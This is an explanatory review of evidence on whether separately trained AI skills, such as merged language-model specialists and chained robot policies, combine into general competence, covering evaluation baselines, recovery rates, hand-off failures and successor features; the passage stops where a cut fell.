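# Do independently trained skills compose into general competence? The evidence and how to judge it

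## What it means for skills to compose, and how to test it

Some AI systems combine separately trained parts. A household robot may run one learned procedure to grasp a cup and another to pour from it. A language model may be the average of several models, one tuned for mathematics, one for programming and one for following instructions. A *skill* here is a learned or written procedure that does one kind of task, such as picking up an object or proving a lemma, and a *specialist* is a model trained mainly on one skill or domain. Skills compose when a system can use them together on tasks that none of its parts learned alone. The open question is whether such a system becomes generally competent, meaning that it performs well on tasks none of its parts were trained for, or can only do what its parts could already do separately.

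If builders could assemble general competence from separate skills, they could train, check and reward each skill on its own, and fix a fault in the programming skill by retraining only that skill. One proposal for safer AI would build general capability out of many narrow services. Another reason to train skills separately is that training on everything at once can go wrong. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), an account of a self-hosted language model for corporate requests, reports that joint training on several rewards repeatedly made the model worse at following strict instructions. Its developers instead trained three specialists, each with its own reward, and then blended their weights. According to *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), leading models are typically trained either in one run over all domains or in separate runs followed by a merge.

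### Some terms from machine learning

A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers called *weights*. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the *loss*, a number that measures error. In *pretraining*, the first stage, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a huge body of text. *Fine-tuning* continues training on a smaller, narrower set of examples. The *base model* is the common starting point from which developers train several specialists, and it may be the pretrained model or a later version.

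*Reinforcement learning* trains a system without example answers. The system acts, a *reward* scores the result, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. For a mathematics problem, the reward might be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule that picks the next action from what the system has observed so far. In a language model, the policy is the network and each action is a token. A *value function* estimates how much reward the system can still expect from its current state. This helps when the reward comes late. For example, a robot that has let a cup slip is in a low-value state before the cup reaches the floor. The policy and value function can both be neural networks, as in the robot-training experiments of *Multi-task Learning with Gradient Guided Policy Specialization* (2017).

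*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output of another, the teacher. The student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than a right-or-wrong signal.

People often confuse joint training with end-to-end training. *Joint training* means training one set of weights on the pooled data or rewards of all the skills. In the simplest version, the trainer minimizes the sum of the tasks' losses. *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble* (2019) defines *end-to-end training* as using a single loss to train all components of a system at once. The system may have one task or many. Suppose a robot has one network that locates objects and another that plans the grasp. Training both on whether the object ends up in the gripper is end-to-end training, even if lifting cups is the robot's only task. A language model trained on pooled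 mathematics and translation data has had joint training. If a developer then freezes it inside a larger program with a search engine and a calculator, the larger program has not been trained end to end.

Evidence against chaining modules is not evidence against pooling training data, or vice versa. In *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, Glasmachers (2017) built contrived problems on which end-to-end training of several connected modules broke down. In the worst case, no module learned anything, although each could learn once the others were trained and frozen. This result is a reason for caution about long chains of modules, but it is little evidence that pooling mathematics data with programming data does harm.

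### Three claims that are often run together

When someone reports that an assembled system works, the report may mean any of three things:

1. The combined system retains each skill. It does mathematics about as well as the mathematics specialist and programs about as well as the programming specialist.
2. It solves *composed tasks*, which need two or more of the trained skills together and on which no specialist was trained.
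3. It does better on tasks unlike any it was trained for.

Only the second and third bear on general competence. Tam, Kant and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Realistic Evaluation of Model Merging for Compositional Generalization*. If a merged model only matches its specialists on their own tasks, the user could have kept the specialists and called the right one each time, so merging mainly saves storage space. They find it more interesting when one model has skills A and B, another has C and D, and a task requires A and C.

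How well a model retains individual skills doesn't reliably predict how well it composes them, so a builder who wants to know about composition has to measure it directly. Tam and colleagues compared eight merging methods on image and language tasks. On images, methods that retained more skill also tended to do better on composed tasks. On language, they tended to do worse, and most methods scored below the unmodified base model on composed tasks. Later work has also found large gaps between single skills and composed tasks. In *ATOM-Bench* (2026), one robot policy scored 83.3% on single skills and 15.8% on composed tasks.

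The third claim needs two distinctions of its own. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, distinguish keeping the base model's performance outside the training range from improving on it. An assembly can fail by gaining nothing on unfamiliar tasks or by losing something the base model had. The other distinction is whether the unfamiliar task needs a new arrangement of known skills or a skill that nobody taught. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) trained models on basic operations with one-dimensional data structures, then asked them to build k-d trees, which organize points in several dimensions and need further operations. The basic skills did not transfer strongly, which counts against the third claim but not the second claim.

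### The test

A fair test of an assembled system has four steps.

1. List the skills, and fix a set of composed tasks before any training starts.
2. Train one specialist per skill from the base model, and record the data and computing time that each one used. Keep the composed tasks out of all training.
3. Combine the specialists, and add whatever the joining step used to the same account.
4. Score the result on single-skill tasks, composed tasks and unfamiliar tasks, next to four baselines: the base model, each specialist, an ideal router that picks the right specialist every time, and a jointly trained model with matched data, compute and parameters (the number of weights).

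A grid is a convenient way to carry out the first step. Tam and colleagues used pictures in 24 categories, such as fruit or tools, and six styles, such as sketches or clip art. They trained each specialist on one category in one style, then tested the merged model on the 120 category-style pairs left out of training. For example, the merged model might be tested on clip-art fruit when one specialist was trained on sketches of fruit and another on clip art of tools.

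Each baseline rules out a different explanation for a good score. The base model might already be able to solve the composed task, or one specialist might solve it alone. In the second case, the task was a poor choice because it didn't require the other skill. Tam and colleagues call the base model, the single-task models and the jointly trained model "oft-neglected" baselines.

The ideal router performs as well as any system that only switches between its parts can. If the combined system beats it on composed tasks, the parts are doing something together that none does alone. The combined system can also beat it on single-skill tasks, which shows that one domain helped another. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports this among mathematics, science and programming.

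An "ideal" router can mean two different things. In *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, Chen (2026) distinguishes a router that must choose one model before seeing any answers from a judge who sees every model's answer and gives credit if any is right. Let p(m) be the probability that model m answers a given question correctly. The best such router succeeds with probability max p(m). If the models succeed or fail independently, the judge gives credit with probability 1 − (1 − p(1))(1 − p(2))…, with one factor for each model. With ten models that each have a 10% chance of being right, the router succeeds 10% of the time and the judge gives credit about 65% of the time.

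The difference is also large on real benchmarks. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) reports average scores of 68.0 for the best single model, 73.1 for a router that knows which model is best for each dataset, and 91.6 for credit in hindsight. A combined system should be compared with the router, since both must commit to one answer. Working routers have trouble getting near that ideal router's score. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) found that several recent routers, including commercial products, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

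The jointly trained model shows what the same resources achieve when the skills aren't trained separately, and it helps diagnose failures. In *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026), merging translation specialists lost most of their gains, while a single model fine-tuned on all the languages came close to the individual models. So the network was big enough to hold all the languages, and the merging caused the loss. If the joint model had also failed, there would have been much less reason to blame the merging.

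### The recovery rate, with an invented example

For the first claim there is a convenient summary number. The *recovery rate* is the share of the specialists' average gain over the base model that the combined model keeps:

recovery rate = (combined − base) / (specialists − base)

Each term is an average over the skills, and each specialist is scored only on its own skill. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition. 100% means the combined model equals the specialists on average, and 0% means it is no better than the base.

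The scores below are invented to show how the number behaves.

| Model | Task A | Task B | Task needing both skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Specialist A | 70 | 35 | 28 |
| Specialist B | 38 | 72 | 30 |
| Combined model | 66 | 69 | 27 |
| Joint model | 71 | 70 | 41 |

On tasks A and B, the base model averages 40, the specialists average 71 on their own tasks, and the combined model averages 67.5. The combined model gains 27.5 points over the base model, compared with the specialists' 31, so its recovery rate is 89%. This is a successful result for a test of retention.

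In the last column, by contrast, the combined model scores 27, which is better than the base but worse than either specialist. A router that sent the whole task to specialist B would score 30. The joint model scores 41, so a network of this size can learn the task from this data. The combined model has kept nearly all of both skills but cannot use them together. If the joint model had also scored 27, it would have been fair to conclude that the task was too hard for all the models.

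The normalized score divides the combined model's score by the specialist's and ignores the base model's, so it can make the combined model look better than the recovery rate does. It is hard to interpret without the base model's score. In Liang and colleagues' main experiment, the base model averaged 70.10 over six skills and the specialists averaged 73.67, so the base model had a normalized score of 95% before any specialist training. TIES, a common merging method, reached 71.61, which is a normalized score of 97% but a recovery rate of only 42%.

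Liang and colleagues compute the ratio from averages rather than averaging each skill's ratio, because some specialists improve very little. Their specialist for agentic business tasks gained only 1.66 points, so a random variation of one point would change that skill's ratio by 60 percentage points.

Averages have the opposite weakness, since a surplus on one skill can offset a loss on another. With the smaller of Wu and colleagues' two base models, adding up the specialists' weight changes gave an average of 63.7, against 57.0 for the base and 63.9 for the specialists, a recovery rate of 97%. But on IFBench, a test of following instructions, the same merged model kept only 10.7 of the specialist's 18.7 points of gain, or 57%, while it scored above the specialist in mathematics. A finer check is to measure what share of the questions a specialist answered correctly the combined model also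 gets right. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) reports this share for one merging method on instruction following as 25.7% before applying its correction and 78.7% after.

The same ratio can be useful outside the trained range. Wang and colleagues used distillation from a single teacher to train a small model on arithmetic problems with 11 to 14 operations. The student kept 93 to 96% of the teacher's gain on these problems and 76 to 86% on problems with 15 to 17 operations.

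### How independent the parts are

"Independently trained" skills can be more or less independent, and most published systems are toward the dependent end. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, distinguishes the main cases. Networks can learn the same task from different random starting weights, the same task from one base model with different settings, or different tasks from one base model. Composition first becomes possible in the third case. Crisostomi's example is merging a model that can program with one that speaks Japanese to get a model that can program in Japanese.

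Skills would be most independent if they were trained on different tasks from different starting weights. This setup is also the least promising for methods that average weights, because two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, and averaging their weights then gives a meaningless result unless the neurons are realigned first. Skills that run one after another, or that pass text to each other, do not have this problem. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, names a shared pretrained starting point as perhaps the most critical condition for merging.

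The base model seems to contribute part of the skills themselves, as well as a common coordinate system. *Will it Merge?* (Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) took small weight updates for 81 language tasks, each of which had brought a model to at least 99% accuracy on its own task, and merged them in random groups. The tasks that survived merging best were those on which the base model had already been more accurate. Similarly, updates that each corrected a single fact survived better when the base model had already given the right answer nearly as much probability as its top answer. Some skills that look separately acquired were therefore already partly present in the base model, and these combine most easily. Skills wholly new to the base model will probably merge less well than the published averages suggest.

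Joining separately trained models often requires data from all their domains, so the training is no longer fully separate. In *KALAVAI*, Kumaresan (2026) fine-tuned specialists without exchanging data, then trained a router for 500 steps on a mixture of all their domains. Multi-teacher distillation needs prompts from every domain; Wu and colleagues used a mixed set of 87,699 examples. Plain averaging needs no data or tuning, but other methods that only do arithmetic on weights usually have a scale factor to set. Tam and colleagues note that methods that need data typically use about 1,000 validation examples.

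These methods are legitimate, but they change what a result supports. If someone trains a router on pooled data, the result does not show that the specialists would have worked together without the trained router. If the pooled data include composed problems, the joining step may itself teach composition. This is plausible because *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) found that models could recombine elementary skills in deeper problems only after training on composed problems that included those skills.

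### Ways a comparison misleads

When a combined system beats a baseline, the easiest explanation to miss is that it has more parameters. Kumaresan fused three specialists, for code, science and fiction, into a system that runs all three on every input. Its average loss was 7.7% lower than that of the best single specialist. But that specialist was the fiction model, which was also scored on code and science, so almost any system with some knowledge of all three domains would beat it. The advantage shrank to 0.47% against a joint model trained for the same total number of steps, and the fused system had about three times as many weights as that model. A jointly trained model with 3.5 times the weights did better than the fused system, with a loss 10.9% lower than the best specialist's. Kumaresan reports all of these figures and argues for the method on grounds of privacy, since contributors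 never pool their data. The fused system also almost exactly matched an ideal assignment of domains to specialists. This shows that it retained the specialists' skills very well, but it isn't evidence for or against its ability to do tasks that combine those skills.

A weak jointly trained baseline makes any assembly of separately trained skills look good. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) re-examined elaborate methods for training on many tasks at once. Simply minimizing the sum of the losses did as well or better when combined with the regularization and stabilization techniques standard in single-task training. The elaborate methods had looked better in earlier work partly because researchers had neglected the simple one.

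The proportions of the data also matter. In Wu and colleagues' experiments with the smaller base model, joint reinforcement learning scored 9.2 points below the specialist on IFBench, which they attribute partly to the 19% share of instruction-following examples in the mixture. The joint run also learned more slowly and was still closing the gap when the other runs stopped, so the choice of stopping point can determine which method scores higher. Wang and colleagues say they did not tune the mixture or the reward balance much for either joint training or multi-teacher distillation.

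Matching compute is harder than it sounds, because joining specialists usually takes much less compute than training them. With the smaller base model, Wu and colleagues used 741 GPU-hours to distill five specialists into one model, compared with 3,042 for joint training. Including the training of the five specialists brings the 741 up to 5,960. Which of these two figures to use depends on whether the specialists already existed for some other reason.

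The most common fault is that benchmarks test skills one at a time. Wu and colleagues ran eight benchmarks, each assigned to one of five domains, so their comparison measures retention. High scores in mathematics, programming and tool use don't show that a model can combine these skills if no task requires two of them at once. When benchmarks do include composed tasks, "unseen" usually means absent from the specialists' training. Wang and colleagues point out that their own labels have this limit, since nobody checked whether the base model had already seen, for example, clip-art fruit in pretraining.

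## Running separately trained skills in sequence

The most direct way to combine skills is to run them one after another. For example, a robot might drive to a cupboard, open it and take out a cup, with a separately trained policy controlling each stage. Nobody has to merge the policies or change their weights. The skills still affect one another, because each has to start from whatever state the previous one left the world in.

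### Skills as options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave the standard description of a skill that runs for many time steps. They call it an *option*, and it has three parts:

- a start set I, the states in which the option may begin;
- a policy π, which picks the actions while the option runs;
- a stopping rule β, which gives the probability of ending in each state.

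An option for opening a door might have a policy that reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it. The option would stop when the door is open, and its start set would contain only states with a door in them. A single action also counts as a one-step option, so a controller can choose between "turn left" and "go to the kitchen" by the same method.

To choose well, the controller keeps an estimate Q(s, o) of the future reward it can expect after starting option o in state s. Suppose the option runs for k steps, collects reward r on the way and ends in state s′. The controller then updates its estimate:

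Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

The maximum is over the options o′ that can start in s′. The step size α sets how far the estimate moves, and the discount γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9 and an option takes three steps, yields no reward and ends in a state with value 10, the estimate moves towards 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29.

The value of an option therefore includes the value of the state where it ends. A controller trained this way learns to avoid a grasp that leaves the cup at an awkward angle if a better one is available. But the update changes only which option the controller picks. The grasp still leaves the cup at the same angle, because its policy was trained separately, on its own reward.

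### What planning over skills was expected to gain

The main hope was that options would make planning and learning faster. Sutton and colleagues illustrated this with a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, where each move goes in the intended direction two times out of three. They wrote eight options by hand, each taking the agent from anywhere in a room to one of that room's two hallways. To plan a route, they repeatedly recomputed the value of every cell from the values of the places reachable from it. With single moves, correct values spread from the goal by one cell per pass. With the hallway options and a goal in a hallway, correct values filled the adjacent rooms after one pass and the whole grid after two. Agents that learned by trial and error also reached the goal much sooner with the options, even in their first episode.

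When Sutton and colleagues moved the goal to the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could not produce a complete plan, because all of them end in hallways. Adding back the single moves solved the problem. Even the best plan built only from a fixed set of options may be worse than the best possible behaviour. Extra options can also slow planning down.

Hand-offs can't fail in this grid because every hallway option ends in a hallway where two further options can start. The planner also has an exact model of where each option leads. In other settings, if option a ends outside the start set of option b, then under the theory the agent skips b. A learned skill rarely comes with a reliable list of the states it can start from, so a controller usually has to test whether the skill can start from the current state by trying it.

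### Building a chain of skills

A designer splits a long task into skills, trains each one on its own reward, and adds a controller that decides which skill to run and when to switch to the next.

*Habitat 2.0* (Szot, Clegg and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Home Assistant Benchmark, a good example because several groups later worked on it. A simulated robot with a wheeled base and one arm does three jobs in furnished apartments. In Tidy House it moves five objects to where they belong. In Prepare Groceries it takes two objects out of an open fridge and puts another in. In Set Table it fetches a bowl from a closed drawer and a piece of fruit from a closed fridge, and closes both afterwards. *Habitat 2.0* splits these jobs into seven skills: navigating, picking, placing, opening the drawer, closing the drawer, opening the fridge and closing the fridge. Tidy House takes 20 skill calls, Prepare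 Groceries 12 and Set Table 15.

Rewards for the separate skills are fairly easy to write. *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* (Gu, Chaplot and colleagues, 2022) rewards the picking skill for moving the gripper toward the object, grasping the right object and returning the arm to a resting position. It penalizes collisions, grasping the wrong object and each time step used. Only the reward for returning to the resting position depends on what the robot will do next. Every skill has to finish with the gripper near that same position so that the next skill can start from there.

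The controller was a classical planner that used symbolic descriptions such as "the bowl is in the drawer". It had perfect knowledge of the facts it needed, so the benchmark tested the skills and the transitions between them rather than planning ability. Deciding when a skill has finished can be difficult. During training, the simulator can confirm that the robot holds the right object, but in Gu and colleagues' tests, the picking skill ended when the gripper held any object and had returned near its resting position, or after 200 steps.

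### Why chains fail

A *hand-off failure* happens when one skill ends in a state from which the next cannot succeed. In examples from Szot and colleagues, the robot stops where its arm can't reach the object, or opens a drawer only partway and then can't get at what is inside. It may also knock over something it will need later, which is especially hard to catch because every skill in between can succeed before the damage matters.

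Even with good hand-offs, a longer chain of skills is more likely to fail. The chance of finishing the chain is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where each p is the chance that a skill succeeds from the states the earlier skills leave. If ten skills each succeed 95% of the time, the chain finishes in 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of runs. If poor hand-offs cut each skill's success rate to 85%, the chain finishes in only about 20%. Someone who tests the skills separately, from tidy starting positions, will still measure 95% for each.

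A chain of ten skills needs a success rate of about 99% per skill to finish 90% of runs. Retrying failed skills is usually an easier way to raise the completion rate. If the controller detects every failure and can retry each skill once with the same 85% chance of success, the success rate per skill rises to about 98% and the chain finishes about 80% of runs. That estimate is optimistic, because a second attempt from the same bad position tends to fail for the same reason as the first.

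### What happened on the Home Assistant Benchmark

In the original experiments, policies trained on individual skills did well. After 100 million simulated time steps, a picking policy succeeded 91.7% of the time in familiar settings and 86.3% in new apartment layouts, though only 52.7% with unfamiliar furniture. Szot and colleagues then tried to train one policy on each whole job. It did very badly, and "despite prolonged effort" they could not find a combined reward that made it perform the skills in sequence.

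In 2021, the chained skills got further through each job than the single policy did, but Gu and colleagues put the original chain's success rate on complete jobs at nearly zero. Success fell with every object the robot had to handle. It fell faster with learned navigation than with perfect navigation, which suggests a problem in the handoff from navigation to manipulation. Hand-coded manipulation had the same problem. On Tidy House, a classical pipeline that mapped its surroundings and planned each arm movement beat the learned skills when navigation was perfect. With learned navigation, it did worse than they did because the robot often stopped where its cameras had a poor view of the workspace.

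Gu and colleagues still ran the skills in sequence, but redefined them so that they would fit together. Each skill should end only in states from which the next can succeed, a criterion close to the start sets in options theory. The original manipulation skills kept the robot's base still, so navigation had to stop in exactly the right place. Gu and colleagues let the manipulation skills drive the base as well, and trained them from positions up to two metres from the object. They also changed the navigation reward to accept any position in a region from which manipulation could start, rather than a single point, and to penalise collisions.

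They trained each skill for 100 million steps and averaged success over the three jobs:

| System | New object positions | New apartment layouts |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for the whole job | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Stationary skills, trained from the wider start positions | 37.7% | 18.1% |
| Stationary skills | 57.4% | 31.1% |
| Stationary skills, collision penalty in navigation | 65.2% | 44.6% |
| Mobile skills | 64.9% | 36.2% |
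| Mobile skills, collision penalty in navigation | 67.9% | 49.2% |
| Mobile skills, region goal and collision penalty | 71.2% | 55.0% |

The full method's 71.2% success rate over chains of 12 to 20 calls corresponds to roughly 97 to 98% per call. In new layouts, adding a collision penalty to the navigation skill improved the stationary chain more than replacing its skills with mobile ones did. Without the penalty, the robot sometimes disturbed its surroundings, for example by bumping the fridge shut before putting the object inside. Preventing one skill from disturbing the environment for the others was therefore part of reducing hand-off failures.

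The second row of the table shows that the obvious fix, training each skill from more starting positions, can lower success. A stationary robot can't reach the object from many of those positions, and training on these impossible cases cut the picking skill's own success rate on Tidy House from 95% to 45%. Mobile skills had a limit too. When Gu and colleagues widened the starting radius from two metres to four, the full method's success rates dropped to 55.2% and 38.9%.

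Several details complicate the comparison in the table. The stationary chain is the 2021 design, yet it went from nearly zero to 57.4% before anyone changed how the skills fit together. Better rewards and training accounted for some of the gain, as did repairs to the benchmark that removed most of the impossible episodes. Gu and colleagues also made Set Table easier by dropping the requirement to put the fruit in the bowl. The single policy's 1.8% is also a weak baseline. The policy learned to carry an object to its destination but not to let go, so the experimenters forced the gripper open at the end of each run. If it was trained for the same 100 million steps as each skill, as the shared training scheme implies, the chain for Tidy House had at least three times as much experience in total.

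The skills were also less reusable than their names suggest. Gu and colleagues trained a separate set for each job, because the same instruction could mean different things in different jobs. For example, opening a drawer moves the object inside, so the object is no longer at the position given to the picking skill.

### Repairs, and what they cost in independence

*VER* (2022), which introduced a faster system for reinforcement learning, also gave manipulation skills control of the base. Each skill trained for 500 million steps. The picking skill scored 90% on its own training task whether or not it could drive, but chains of skills that could drive did better on the full jobs, an improvement that testing the picking skill alone could not have detected. With the navigation skill removed, the robot still reached and picked up the first object in 50% of Tidy House runs and delivered it in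 20%, although the manipulation skills were not designed to need navigation.

One repair is to give a skill more freedom to correct a bad start. Gu and colleagues describe two others from earlier work. The first is a *transition policy*, an extra skill that moves the robot from where one existing skill ends to where the next can begin. It leaves both existing skills unchanged, but the earlier method relies on random exploration to find the transition. Random movements are unlikely to recover a cup that the gripper has dropped behind the sofa.

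The alternative is to train a skill to end in states from which the next skill can start. This method, called *terminal-state regularization*, gives the first skill extra reward when its final states resemble the starting states of the second. The reward comes from adversarial training, in which a network learns to distinguish the two groups of states and the first skill gets more reward when the network confuses them.

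These repairs differ in how much separate training they preserve. A transition policy belongs to one pair of skills, so a library of 20 skills could need up to 380 of them, one for each ordered pair, although most pairs would never occur. Terminal-state regularization ties the first skill to the second, so replacing the second may mean retraining the first. Widening the set of states a skill can start from doesn't tie it to a particular neighbour. The region goal couples skills mildly, since it uses the manipulation skills' permitted starting positions as targets for navigation. Wide start sets and a fixed finishing pose are better suited to replacing skills one at a time, as long as the skill can still learn from the wider set.

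### When a single policy became viable

By 2023, two groups had trained single policies that could do a shorter job, moving one object from one place to another. Huang, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Skill Transformer*, trained one network to imitate 10,000 demonstrations. At each step the network first predicts which skill the situation calls for, then predicts the movement. In the harder episodes the object, its destination or both are inside closed containers, and nobody tells the robot which ones to open. These were the success rates in apartments the network had not seen:

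| System | Nothing closed | Object or destination closed in | Both closed in | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chained skills, fixed plan | 53.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.3% |
| Chained skills, correct plan supplied | 58.7% | 12.7% | 6.3% | 22.6% |
| Chained imitation skills, correct plan supplied | 15.3% | 1.7% | 0.3% | 5.0% |
| Skill Transformer | 37.0% | 15.8% | 8.0% | 19.2% |

The first two rows use Gu and colleagues' mobile skills. The chain beat the single network, 53% to 37%, on episodes where their fixed plan of navigate, pick, navigate, place was correct. It failed on all other episodes because the plan had no step for opening anything. When given the correct plan, the chain was slightly ahead overall but behind on episodes with closed containers.

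The single network could also retry a step. In another test, Huang and colleagues shut the drawer after the robot had opened it. The single network's rate of picking up the object fell from 26.8% to 19.5%, and the chain's fell from 24.0% to 0.5%. The chain could not repeat a failed skill, so much of the gap is due to its simple controller rather than to training the skills separately. A controller that checked the drawer and called the opening skill again might have closed some of the gap.

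The third row of the table is a better test of separate training. Huang and colleagues trained one imitation policy per skill, using the same demonstrations as for the single network trained on all the skills. Run in sequence with the correct plan, the separate policies succeeded in 5.0% of episodes, compared with 19.2% for the single network. Retrying may explain part of this difference too, but the gap was wide even when nothing was closed.

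The single network still depended on separately trained skills, because its demonstrations came from a chain of Gu and colleagues' skills. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy on the whole task by reinforcement learning alone, it scored 0% after 100 million steps.

*Galactic* (Berges, Szot and colleagues, 2023) trained one policy without the demonstrations, using far more experience. Its simulator was fast enough to give the policy 5 billion steps in 46 hours, equivalent to about 20 years of robot time and roughly 17 times the total for three separate skills at 100 million steps each. The policy moved the object correctly in 86.7% of new episodes. The same design, trained directly in Habitat 2.0 for a similar length of time, completed only about 200 million steps and scored 0%. It had learned to pick the object up but struggled to put it down, much like the single policy that never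 let go of the object.

The speed came partly from simplified physics. A dropped object in Galactic snaps to the surface below and can't roll away. When Berges and colleagues moved the trained policy to Habitat 2.0, its success rate fell to 26.4%. They had also helped the policy during training by blocking the "drop" and "stop" actions until the gripper was near the destination. The task is also much shorter than the original jobs. Tidy House requires five such moves, and a policy that succeeds at each with probability 86.7% would complete all five 49% of the time.

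### Does hierarchy help beyond exploration?

The single policies that failed all had to complete a long series of correct actions before receiving the reward for finishing, and a policy that starts out acting at random almost never gets that far. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, asked whether this problem explains the advantage of hierarchical systems in general.

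The experiments used four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze or pushes blocks. In the main method, a high-level policy sets a new target position every ten steps and a low-level policy learns to reach it. This method did well on tasks where ordinary single-level policies made almost no progress. One explanation is that target positions are easier to learn about than joint movements. Another is that the robot reaches more useful places by moving from target to target than by moving its joints at random.

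To separate the explanations, Nachum and colleagues trained an ordinary single-level policy, which they called a *shadow agent*, alongside the hierarchical one. The shadow agent got 70% of its training data from its own attempts and 30% from the hierarchical system's. If hierarchy mainly made learning easier, the shadow agent should have lagged behind even with good data. It matched the hierarchical system on three of the four tasks and fell slightly short on the fourth, provided that it learned from rewards added up over several steps.

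They then removed the hierarchy. In one version, the robot switched every few steps between a policy trained for the task and another trained to reach random targets. In the other, it switched among five policies all trained for the task. Each version matched the hierarchical system on three of the four tasks. So on these tasks, most of the hierarchy's benefit came from better exploration, which simpler methods could also provide.

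Nachum and colleagues' study undermines the inference from "the chain learned this task and the single policy didn't" to "the task needs separate skills", but it doesn't test the reuse of separately trained skills. In their systems, the high and low levels learn together on a single task. Nachum and colleagues say that they did not test transfer to other tasks, which is the main reason for keeping a library of skills. They also found some benefit in modularity itself, since merging the levels into one network with several outputs made performance worse.

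The household results fit this reading. Skill Transformer is similar to a shadow agent because it is a single network that learned from a hierarchical system's experience. Galactic made up for the missing exploration with a very large amount of training experience. The skill chains of 2021 and 2022 probably outperformed single policies largely because the single policies hardly ever reached the end of the task during training. Chaining therefore has a practical advantage when experience is hard to collect, as it is on a real robot, but that advantage may disappear with more data or good demonstrations.

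### Long household tasks in 2026

Robot skills have since moved to *vision-language-action* models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Each skill can handle more objects and wordings than the skills of 2021, but hand-offs between skills remain a problem. In *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested the same trained skills alone and in chains on BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated benchmark of household chores.

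In one study, researchers cut recordings of human-controlled robots into segments, one per skill. They trained π0.5, an existing vision-language-action model, on all the segments together, then specialised copies of it for groups of skills. The skills were therefore only partly independent. A separate agent chose which skill to call, and every 200 simulator steps another model checked the camera images to see whether the skill had finished. The agent could then move on, retry or change the plan.

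Rui and colleagues tested each skill separately, starting from a clean state taken from the human recordings. Picking up succeeded in 28 of 29 trials, opening doors in 7 of 7 and navigation in 27 of 35. They also chained the skills, starting each one where the previous one had stopped. Almost no chained run completed its task, and the gap from the separate tests is at least as striking as the one in ATOM-Bench. On average, a run completed 19.5% of the steps in a reference plan, with task averages ranging from 50% for turning on a radio to zero for hiding Easter eggs.

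Compounding errors explain only part of the low completion rates. Suppose a 12-step plan repeats navigate, pick up, navigate and put down three times, and each skill keeps its success rate from the separate tests. An average run without retries would complete about 40% of the plan. Runs on the experiment's three 12-step tasks completed an average of 22%, 8% and 0%, even with retries. The samples are small, one person scored the progress, and not all the real plans follow this pattern, but the shortfall is large enough to suggest that bad starting states substantially reduced progress.

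Skills failed more often because they started from a messy state and ran out of time before reaching a good one than because the agent moved on too early. Rui and colleagues tested a stricter check that counted navigation as finished only when the target was within arm's reach. This revealed 12 more cases in which the robot wasn't ready for the next skill and led to 25 more attempts to reposition it. The radio task then succeeded, but control failures remained the most common kind. A better check can detect that the robot is in the wrong place, but the navigation skill still has to be able to get it from there to the right one.

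For this reason, Rui and colleagues doubt that more clean demonstrations would close the gap. They recommend collecting training data from the states that chains actually produce. They also propose checking at every boundary that the current skill has completed its task and that the next one can start. The second check would depend on which skill comes next. After "go to the can", seeing the can might be enough if the robot only has to report the can's location, but not if it has to pick the can up.

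Rui and colleagues did not train a single vision-language-action policy on whole tasks, so we don't know whether one would do better on these chores. They kept a separate high-level planner, but that doesn't show what the strongest robots use, because they were diagnosing failures rather than trying for the best score. The skill segments came from recordings of complete chores, so researchers could train one policy on the uncut recordings and score it on the same tasks, with the same time limits and chances to retry.

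## When separately learned skills are guaranteed to combine

In a few narrow settings, researchers have proved that separately learned skills combine correctly without further training. The proofs rest on explicit assumptions, which a builder can check against a real task. In all of these settings, every skill's estimates feed into each decision. Skills that run one after another in a chain have no such guarantee, because the chain can fail even when every skill passes its own test.

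### Reusing old policies for a new reward

Suppose a delivery robot has learned to fetch bread and, separately, to fetch milk, and its owner now wants both. The streets and shops are the same as before, and only the reward has changed. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out a method for this situation. It starts by writing the reward as a weighted sum:

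r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w

Here φ is a list of *features*, numbers that record what happened in one step, such as whether the robot bought bread and whether it bought milk. The weights w are how much each feature is worth in the current task. Fetching bread has weights (1, 0), fetching milk has (0, 1) and fetching both has (1, 1).

The value of an action is the discounted reward that the robot can expect if it takes the action and then follows a given policy. Since the weights stay the same from step to step, they can move outside the sum:

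Q(s, a) = E[φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + γ²φ₃·w + …] = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …] · w = ψ(s, a) · w

A policy's *successor features* ψ are the discounted amounts of each feature it will collect. They don't depend on the weights, so a robot that has learned ψ for its bread policy can find that policy's value on any new task by multiplying ψ by the new weights.

The second part of the method, *generalized policy improvement*, chooses the actions. In each state, the robot works out the value of every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value:

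π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

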